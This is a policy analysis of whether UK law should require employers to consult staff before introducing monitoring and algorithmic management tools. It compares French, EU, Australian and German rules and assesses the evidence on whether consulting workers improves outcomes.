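French companies with at least 11 employees must hold elections for a social and economic committee, which represents staff to management. In companies with at least 50, the Labour Code requires the employer to consult the committee before introducing new technology and before deciding to use any means of monitoring employees. The committee can bring in an expert to examine the plans.

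Staff representatives normally have one month to give their opinion, or two if they appoint an expert. If they give no opinion by then, the law treats it as negative, but the employer can go ahead either way. Representatives therefore cannot delay a tool by refusing to answer, and a company knows roughly when it can start using it. A similar rule would be a sensible answer to the UK government's question about time limits, although it would give representatives little leverage after the deadline.

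A French staff committee's strongest power is to ask a judge to suspend a tool that the employer has introduced too early. On 14 February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend several AI tools that it had begun piloting before its committee had finished considering them. The company argued that it was only experimenting, but the judge found that employees were already using the tools, at least in part, so the pilot was a first stage of rolling them out. The suspension applied until the consultation ended, and the company faced a financial penalty for any breach.

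The order was an urgent measure from a court of first instance, so it does not bind other French courts. It did not rule against the tools themselves, and the company could switch them back on after the consultation even if the committee objected.

The Nanterre approach would still be a useful precedent for Option B, which leaves unclear whether employers must consult before a pilot. Under this approach, the warehouse could test its scoring software on invented data or last year's logs without consulting anyone, but it would have to consult before testing the software on pickers during their shifts.

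Representatives who have to comment on the score before anyone has used it may miss its worst faults. To deal with this, an Act could require a brief consultation on the terms of a pilot, such as its length and whether low scores carry penalties, and a fuller one once the results are in.

### European Union: notice for most workers, consultation for platform workers

The EU's AI Act gives workers much weaker rights than German or French law. Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before it uses a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk uses include recruitment, dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring. The article does not require the employer to consult them, though it leaves stronger national rights in place.

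It has not started to apply either. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the European Parliament and member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone the Act's duties for these uses until December 2027. Even then, it will not cover tools outside the Act's definition of AI, so a system that applies a fixed rule to scanner logs might not be covered.

The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps. Companies must consult workers' representatives before they introduce automated monitoring or decision-making systems or make substantial changes to them. The representatives can use an expert, and the company must pay for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country concerned. If workers have no representatives, the company must inform them directly.

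The directive also requires companies to provide a private channel for workers to contact each other. A similar rule in Britain would make it easier for delivery riders to choose representatives, because they could use the app to discuss candidates as well as to vote.

The directive's consultation rights cover only workers in an employment relationship. Self-employed people receive information and human review of important decisions, but their representatives have no equivalent right to be consulted about changes to the system. The directive partly makes up for this by presuming that people are employees if the platform controls their work. Britain has no such presumption, so it matters more whether Option B covers limb (b) workers.

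It is too early to learn much from how the directive works. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three that had done so: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Eight, including Germany, had not even published a draft. When the deadline arrived, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*). The directive does not say exactly what a "substantial" change is, so national laws and courts will have to define it, and Britain could learn from how they do so.

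The Commission may extend some of these protections to ordinary workplaces. It is preparing a Quality Jobs Act, and the subjects under consideration include algorithmic management and "excessive monitoring" (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). Employers' groups and unions had until 28 September to comment. In July, *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, noted that the Commission might not propose new measures in all five areas it was considering. In August, DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* said it was still unclear whether there would be one directive or several laws.

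On 30 November, an article in Social Europe reported that Roxana Mînzatu, the responsible commissioner, hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal for a Quality Jobs Act in early December. The Commission was still preparing to present it that month when Castania's *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità* covered the demands of Europe's socialist parties. The proposal would only begin the legislative process. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, five years before the deadline for national laws. On the same timetable, the Quality Jobs Act would reach workplaces at the end of 2031.

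The Social Europe article argues that the Act should promote collective bargaining over algorithmic management, because an invitation to comment shortly before installation gives workers no real influence. This criticism is fair to a point and would apply to the lighter version of Option B. It is weaker against the French system, where representatives can bring in an expert and a judge can suspend a tool if the employer does not wait for the representatives' opinion.

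### Australia: 14 days' notice, and a proposal for more

In New South Wales, an employer must usually give employees 14 days' notice of surveillance and tell them what kind it is, how often it will happen and how long it will last, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The employer does not need their agreement, and the law gives them no right to negotiate. Monitoring them secretly without a magistrate's permission is an offence.

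Under current British law, the insurer could email its staff on Friday and switch on its software on Monday. A fixed notice period of 14 days would give employees time to ask questions or contact a union, though the employer would not have to answer. California takes a similar approach in privacy regulations that took effect in January 2026. Larger businesses must notify workers before using automated technology for significant decisions about them, and have until 1 January 2027 to comply for tools already in use.

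Victoria generally does not require employers even to notify staff of surveillance. In May 2025, a parliamentary committee there made 18 recommendations on workplace surveillance. It wanted employers to give 14 days' written notice, to show that surveillance was necessary and proportionate, and to consult employees before introducing or changing it. The state government supported 15 of the recommendations "in principle", including the one on consultation.

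According to the Mondaq briefing, that support means only that the government likes the aim of a recommendation and may choose another way to achieve it. Ministers wanted to consider how a new duty to consult would fit with existing health and safety law, much as techUK wants the British government to do. In July 2026, Information Age reports, Victoria proposed letting employers collect biometric data only when no less intrusive alternative exists, and banning the use of biometrics to read workers' emotions.

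New South Wales has also begun to move beyond requiring notice. In late 2025, its government introduced legislation on AI and automated systems that allocate work, which would let unions investigate those systems. A union inspector with access to a warehouse's system might be able to tell whether its scoring formula treats a broken scanner as idleness, which a picker could not learn from even a clear letter about the score.

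### What Britain could not copy without works councils

The German and French systems depend on representatives who are already in place when an employer starts considering software. A works council that negotiated over a scanner in 2024 can recognise a troublesome update in 2026, and it may know which promises the company has broken since. Under Option B, a British employer without a recognised union might hold an election for a single negotiation. The representatives would then return to their ordinary jobs, and nobody would be responsible for noticing if the supplier later changed the scoring formula.

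Standing bodies also make the remedies easier to enforce. A German works council can go to court quickly because it already exists, has its own legal rights and can usually make the employer pay its lawyer. Four pickers elected two weeks earlier would find it much harder to get an urgent order against the company that sets their shifts. If Parliament wants tribunals to suspend monitoring tools, it will have to decide who can apply for an order and who pays the legal costs.

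German workers have the protection of section 87 only if their workplace has a works council. Only 7% of workplaces do, though they employ about a third of private-sector staff, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). Employers of the other two-thirds need only comply with data protection and other general law. In this respect, Option B could reach further than the German rule, because an employer without a union would have to arrange for staff to choose representatives instead of waiting for them to form a council.

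Britain could get some of the continuity of works councils without creating them. An Act could set a minimum term of two years for representatives, whereas redundancy law lets the employer decide how long they serve, and give the same representatives the right to hear about later changes. It would also need to guarantee them paid time for the work and perhaps the help of an expert, since few pickers will know how to read a scoring formula.

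## Does consulting workers change how the technology turns out?

Consulting workers can lead to a better monitoring tool, but researchers have not shown that it usually does. They know even less about what happens when the law makes a reluctant employer consult. The UK government sounds more confident in its consultation paper, which says that employers who inform and consult workers are more likely to spot risks early, design a better system and win trust in the results. It also repeats a longer list of benefits from Acas, including less conflict, absence and staff turnover.

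These claims are hard to test because employers that consult differ from those that don't. A warehouse company that asks its pickers for their views before buying scoring software probably has better managers than one that announces the software by email. If the software then works well, the consultation may not have contributed. Researchers have tried several ways around this problem, but none solves it completely.

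### An experiment in three German firms

The most direct test comes from the OECD, a research and policy organisation whose members are mostly rich countries. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) took a computer simulation of an algorithmic management system to three German manufacturing firms. Changing the simulated system affected both the firm's productivity and the quality of workers' jobs. Participants used the simulation to explore different design features and held a group discussion to agree on a set of them, according to *ОЕСР* (НРАТ, 2025), a notice from Ukraine's national repository of academic texts.

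Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they believed would keep the firm's productivity gains and improve the jobs.

Something similar could happen at the British warehouse that wants to score its pickers. Suppose managers plan to update each score every minute, and the pickers say they would spend the whole shift worrying about it. If a simulation showed that daily updates were almost as useful for planning shifts, the two sides could settle on those, an option managers might never have tried on their own.

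However, the participants were judging a simulation, so the experiment does not show that a factory would maintain its productivity after using the agreed system for a year. One of the summary points in Social Europe's article about the experiment is that consultation "preserved productivity gains", but the main text correctly says that the designs were "judged to preserve" them.

The experiment also shows only that consultation can produce a good compromise. Ministers deciding whether to make consultation compulsory would want to know how often it does so, and how much better the result is than the system managers would have chosen alone. Three firms are too few to establish how often. Milanez calls for research with more participants, in more industries and countries.

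### Workplaces with representatives monitor more

Larger studies cover thousands of real workplaces, but they mainly measure how common the technology is rather than its quality. *Contested Transparency* (Burdin, Dughera and colleagues, 2023) used a 2019 survey of more than 21,000 European workplaces with at least ten employees. About a quarter had a trade union, works council or other official body representing staff, and 27% used data analytics to monitor employees' performance.

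Workplaces with representatives were 3.6 percentage points more likely to monitor staff in this way, or about 30 in every 100 instead of 26. This estimate accounts for differences in country, industry, size, age, workforce and market competition. Workplaces with representatives were also more likely to have expanded their monitoring in the previous three years.

Burdin and colleagues explain this with a model in which representatives have two opposite effects. They limit the employer's freedom to punish people using the data, which makes monitoring less useful for threatening slow workers. But they also make staff less hostile to monitoring, so the employer loses less goodwill by introducing it. The survey results suggest that the second effect is larger.

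The gap was wider in workplaces where many people did complex work, which fits this explanation because earlier research found that monitoring most often backfires there. But the model also predicts that monitoring will be less common where worker representatives have a say over dismissals, since their involvement makes it less useful as a threat, and it was more common in those workplaces.

Statistical controls can only account for what the survey recorded. A well-run company might both get on with its staff representatives and buy new analytics software, without one causing the other. The researchers therefore used a second method, based on laws that let staff elect representatives once a workplace reaches a certain size. If the threshold is 50 employees, a workplace with 52 should be much like one with 48, except that its staff can ask for representatives. This comparison also pointed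 to more monitoring where staff had representatives.

Burdin and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their method. The survey recorded size, representation and monitoring at the same time, so the technology could have affected the number of staff. Some countries set their thresholds for the whole company rather than for each workplace. Staff at employers above the threshold may also never have used their right.

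*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) found a similar pattern for robots and other advanced digital tools in more than 20,000 European workplaces. It concludes that the results cast doubt on the idea that representation discourages employers from adopting technology. An earlier version, *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (2022), also reported more training and no evidence of job losses. Burdin and Landini also worked on the project discussed above, so these findings are not fully independent confirmation of it.

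These findings weaken techUK's argument that a duty to consult would deter investment. They give less support to the government's claim, because a count of workplaces with monitoring software does not show whether the software is fair or accurate. A union that wants less monitoring might not welcome them.

A result in another version of the monitoring paper comes closer to addressing the quality of the technology. Burdin and the same colleagues found that monitoring was associated with more process innovation, meaning new ways of producing or delivering things. The link was strongest where staff had representatives and many staff did complex jobs. Perhaps representatives encouraged managers to use the data to fix bottlenecks. But innovative companies may simply buy more software, and the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

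### What happened when the law gave workers a say

A new law makes a better test because employers do not choose whether it applies to them. A 1991 Finnish law gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on company boards or advisory councils, mainly to improve communication between managers and staff. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) estimated the law's effects using difference-in-differences.

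The method compares changes over time in firms that a law covers with changes in firms that it does not. If productivity rose by 5% in the covered firms and by 4% in the others over the same years, the method would attribute the extra percentage point to the law. The comparison works even if the larger firms were better run to begin with, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. That assumption may not hold here, because Finland went through a severe recession in the early 1990s, which may have affected large and small firms differently.

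The Finnish law slightly raised productivity, firms' chances of survival, and the amount of capital, such as machinery, that firms used for each worker. The increase in capital is probably the best evidence against the idea that listening to staff puts employers off investing. Workers gained less, as Harju and colleagues found no effect on how many people chose to leave their jobs and at most small improvements in other measures of job quality. Shop-floor representation, which Finland introduced in 2008, had similarly limited effects.

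These rights concerned the general running of the company, so consulting staff about one tool could have a larger or smaller effect. Still, the Finnish results are hard to reconcile with Acas's suggestion that consultation reduces staff turnover.

German works councils have much stronger powers, and research on robots suggests larger benefits. A study by two German research institutes, ifo and the IAB, covered in Reporter.gr's *ifo*, draws on an annual survey of about 15,000 businesses. Before introducing robots, plants with works councils were about 10% more productive than those without, a difference that could have been due to chance. Afterwards, they were almost 30% more productive. Three years after the robots arrived, production workers' relative earnings were about 10% higher than in similar plants without councils, although other staff in plants with councils received smaller pay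 rises.

Better communication may explain part of the productivity gap. IZA World of Labor's *Do works councils raise or lower firm productivity?*, a review of the research, lists better information flow and more trust among the advantages of works councils. But staff do not elect councils at random, and the plants that had them may have been better placed to use robots anyway. Workers may also resent a scoring system that judges how they do a physical task, even if they would welcome a robot that takes the task over.

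Comparisons between countries show larger differences but are harder to interpret. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports an OECD survey in which 67% of US firms used software to sanction workers, against 4% in Europe. The article's headline attributes the gap to the law. That may well be right, but European countries also have stricter rules on data protection and dismissal, so consultation rights can't explain the whole gap.

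American firms also use more of this software. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that 76% of US managers said their firm had at least ten of the 15 kinds of algorithmic management tool in the survey, while European firms most often had between three and five. Britain was not one of the six countries surveyed.

### Does consultation slow employers down?

The adoption studies are better evidence about whether representatives deter employers from adopting the technology than about whether they delay its adoption. The surveys count a company as having a scoring system whether it switched the system on after a week or after two years of argument with its works council.

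There is also some evidence that representatives deter adoption. Burdin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Genz and others which found that German works councils reduced the use of digital technologies, but increased it in plants where many employees did physically demanding work. One possible reason is that councils welcome machines that relieve workers of heavy labour but see new office software as a threat. If so, the results from those plants are a poor guide to monitoring, which does not make work less physically demanding.

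Stettes (2024), in *Digitale und ökologische Transformation, betriebliche Konfliktfelder und die Rolle von Betriebsräten*, reports that 56% of companies in Germany introducing new processes had conflicts over the resulting reorganisation. In four out of ten, managers, employees and works councils argued over matters such as staffing plans and flexible forms of employment.

But conflict does not necessarily mean delay, and reorganisations cause arguments whether or not the law requires consultation. A dispute before the launch may replace a worse one afterwards. The company loses some time if the warehouse's pickers object to the score in March, but it could face grievances and resignations in its busiest weeks if they find out in November that they have lost their Saturday shifts because of heavy boxes. The 56% figure does not distinguish between these cases, so it neither confirms nor refutes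 techUK's warning about friction.

### Consulting too late, or consulting only managers

In the OECD's older surveys of manufacturing and finance in seven countries, workers who said their employer had consulted them tended to report better experiences with AI, as did those who had received training. The workers surveyed were mostly positive about AI, and four in five of those who used it said it had improved their performance. The surveys do not rule out the possibility that good employers simply do more for their workers in general, including training and consulting them.

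Employers can also mean different things by "consult". A more recent OECD survey questioned over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. According to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, 63% of firms said they consulted workers, but they mainly consulted managers. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD and wants more collective bargaining, so it had a reason to draw attention to this, but the finding is still worrying. By that definition, the warehouse could discuss its scoring software with four shift supervisors and report that it had consulted its workforce.

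The best recent British evidence is about call centres. Social Europe's *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* describes a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers and interviews with union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of call handlers said their employer recorded their voice constantly. The recordings typically fed into sentiment analysis, software that tries to judge a call's emotional tone. Representatives said the resulting scores could affect variable pay by up to 40%.

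Employers often consulted staff only after deciding to adopt the software, when staff had little chance to influence how it would affect pay or discipline. Representatives worried that the software might mark people down for their accent, or disadvantage neurodiverse colleagues. An employer could have asked suppliers about this before choosing one, but afterwards staff could only report scores that had dropped for no obvious reason.

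In the survey, workers felt less negative about the software where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. This supports the case for a right of challenge, although employers that offer a good appeals process may also be fairer in other ways, which could explain the difference. The survey measured workers' feelings about the software, so it does not show whether the scores became more accurate.

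Worker representatives make a difference only when they have decisions to influence. Burdin and colleagues found that where managers reported no recent decisions in an area such as training or working time, workplaces with representatives were no more likely to use monitoring than those without. Among workplaces that had made decisions about training, work organisation or working time, monitoring was most common where representatives had real influence over the outcome. Similarly, TUAC cites evidence from the Nordic countries that algorithmic management did less harm where workers had substantial influence over company decisions.

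Britain's 2004 consultation regulations are a poor test of whether a legal duty would prevent token consultation, because they apply only on request and need not cover technology. Option B would cover the technology directly, but it would change little in these call centres unless Parliament also required employers to start consulting before they had decided.

### What the Gallup figures measure

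The only business statistics the UK government gives to support engaging workers come from Gallup, a polling and consultancy company. Business units in the top half for employee engagement are more than twice as likely to succeed as those in the bottom half. Units in the top 1% have nearly five times the success rate of those in the bottom 1%. Gallup measures success by 11 indicators, including profitability, customer loyalty, safety incidents and staff turnover.

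To illustrate the first figure, a retailer might have 100 shops, 50 in each half of the engagement ranking. If 34 of the more engaged shops succeed and 16 of the others do, the more engaged half has slightly more than twice the success rate, a difference large enough that the retailer would want to know the reason.

Consultation need not be the reason. Engagement measures employees' attitudes to their work, and a shop can score highly because the pay is good and the manager is kind, even if nobody asked staff about the new cameras. Success may also produce engagement, since people tend to be happier in a busy shop that pays bonuses than in one about to close.

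The government does not estimate how much engagement rises when an employer consults staff about monitoring, or how much of the link between engagement and success is cause and effect. It would need both estimates to use Gallup's figures as evidence for consultation. The Finnish research suggests that the rise in engagement could be small, because giving workers representation did not change how many of them chose to leave, and staff turnover is one of Gallup's 11 indicators.

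Comparing the top and bottom 1% is even less useful. These are the most enthusiastic and most miserable workplaces, and consulting staff about a handheld scanner will not move a company from one group to the other.

### From German works councils to a British warehouse

How well the foreign findings apply to Britain depends on why consultation works. It may work because workers know things managers don't. Warehouse pickers know how often the scanners break and how long they wait for a forklift, and managers can use that knowledge whether or not the pickers have any power. If so, the findings would apply in almost any British workplace. But consultation may instead work because representatives can withhold their agreement, so managers have to offer them something. In that case the findings would apply much less under Option B, because the employer could usually go ahead anyway.

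The German experiment can't separate the two. The managers who took part work in firms with works councils, and German law requires them to reach agreement with those councils before introducing monitoring, so they are used to looking for a compromise. A British manager consulting newly elected staff representatives might listen just as carefully, or might hear them out without seriously considering what they say.

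Finland is a better guide to Option B in this respect, especially to the lighter model, because its law was mainly about communication. Firms became slightly more productive, as one would expect if managers learnt something useful from staff. Jobs hardly improved, which suggests that workers need bargaining power as well as a hearing to share in the benefits. This is an interpretation of one country's experience, but it fits the international evidence. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) found that talks between employers and workers achieved more where employers could not easily walk away and where workers had support for acting together.

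The finding that representatives do not deter monitoring probably applies more easily to Britain. Burdin and colleagues compared workplaces just above and below the size at which employees gain the right to representation, leaving out countries where that size is below ten employees. That should exclude Germany, where it is five, so German works councils are unlikely to explain the result. The broader link between representation and monitoring also held when they looked only at countries that give representatives special rights over monitoring technology.

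In the British call centres, by contrast, employers often consulted too late even though the workers had union representatives, which most private-sector workplaces lack. A company with no union is unlikely to do better voluntarily. If the law made the warehouse consult its 200 pickers before it bought the scoring software, managers would very probably hear about the heavy boxes and the broken scanners. They would have good reason to fix a score that misled them, but much less reason to give up penalties they believed were working.
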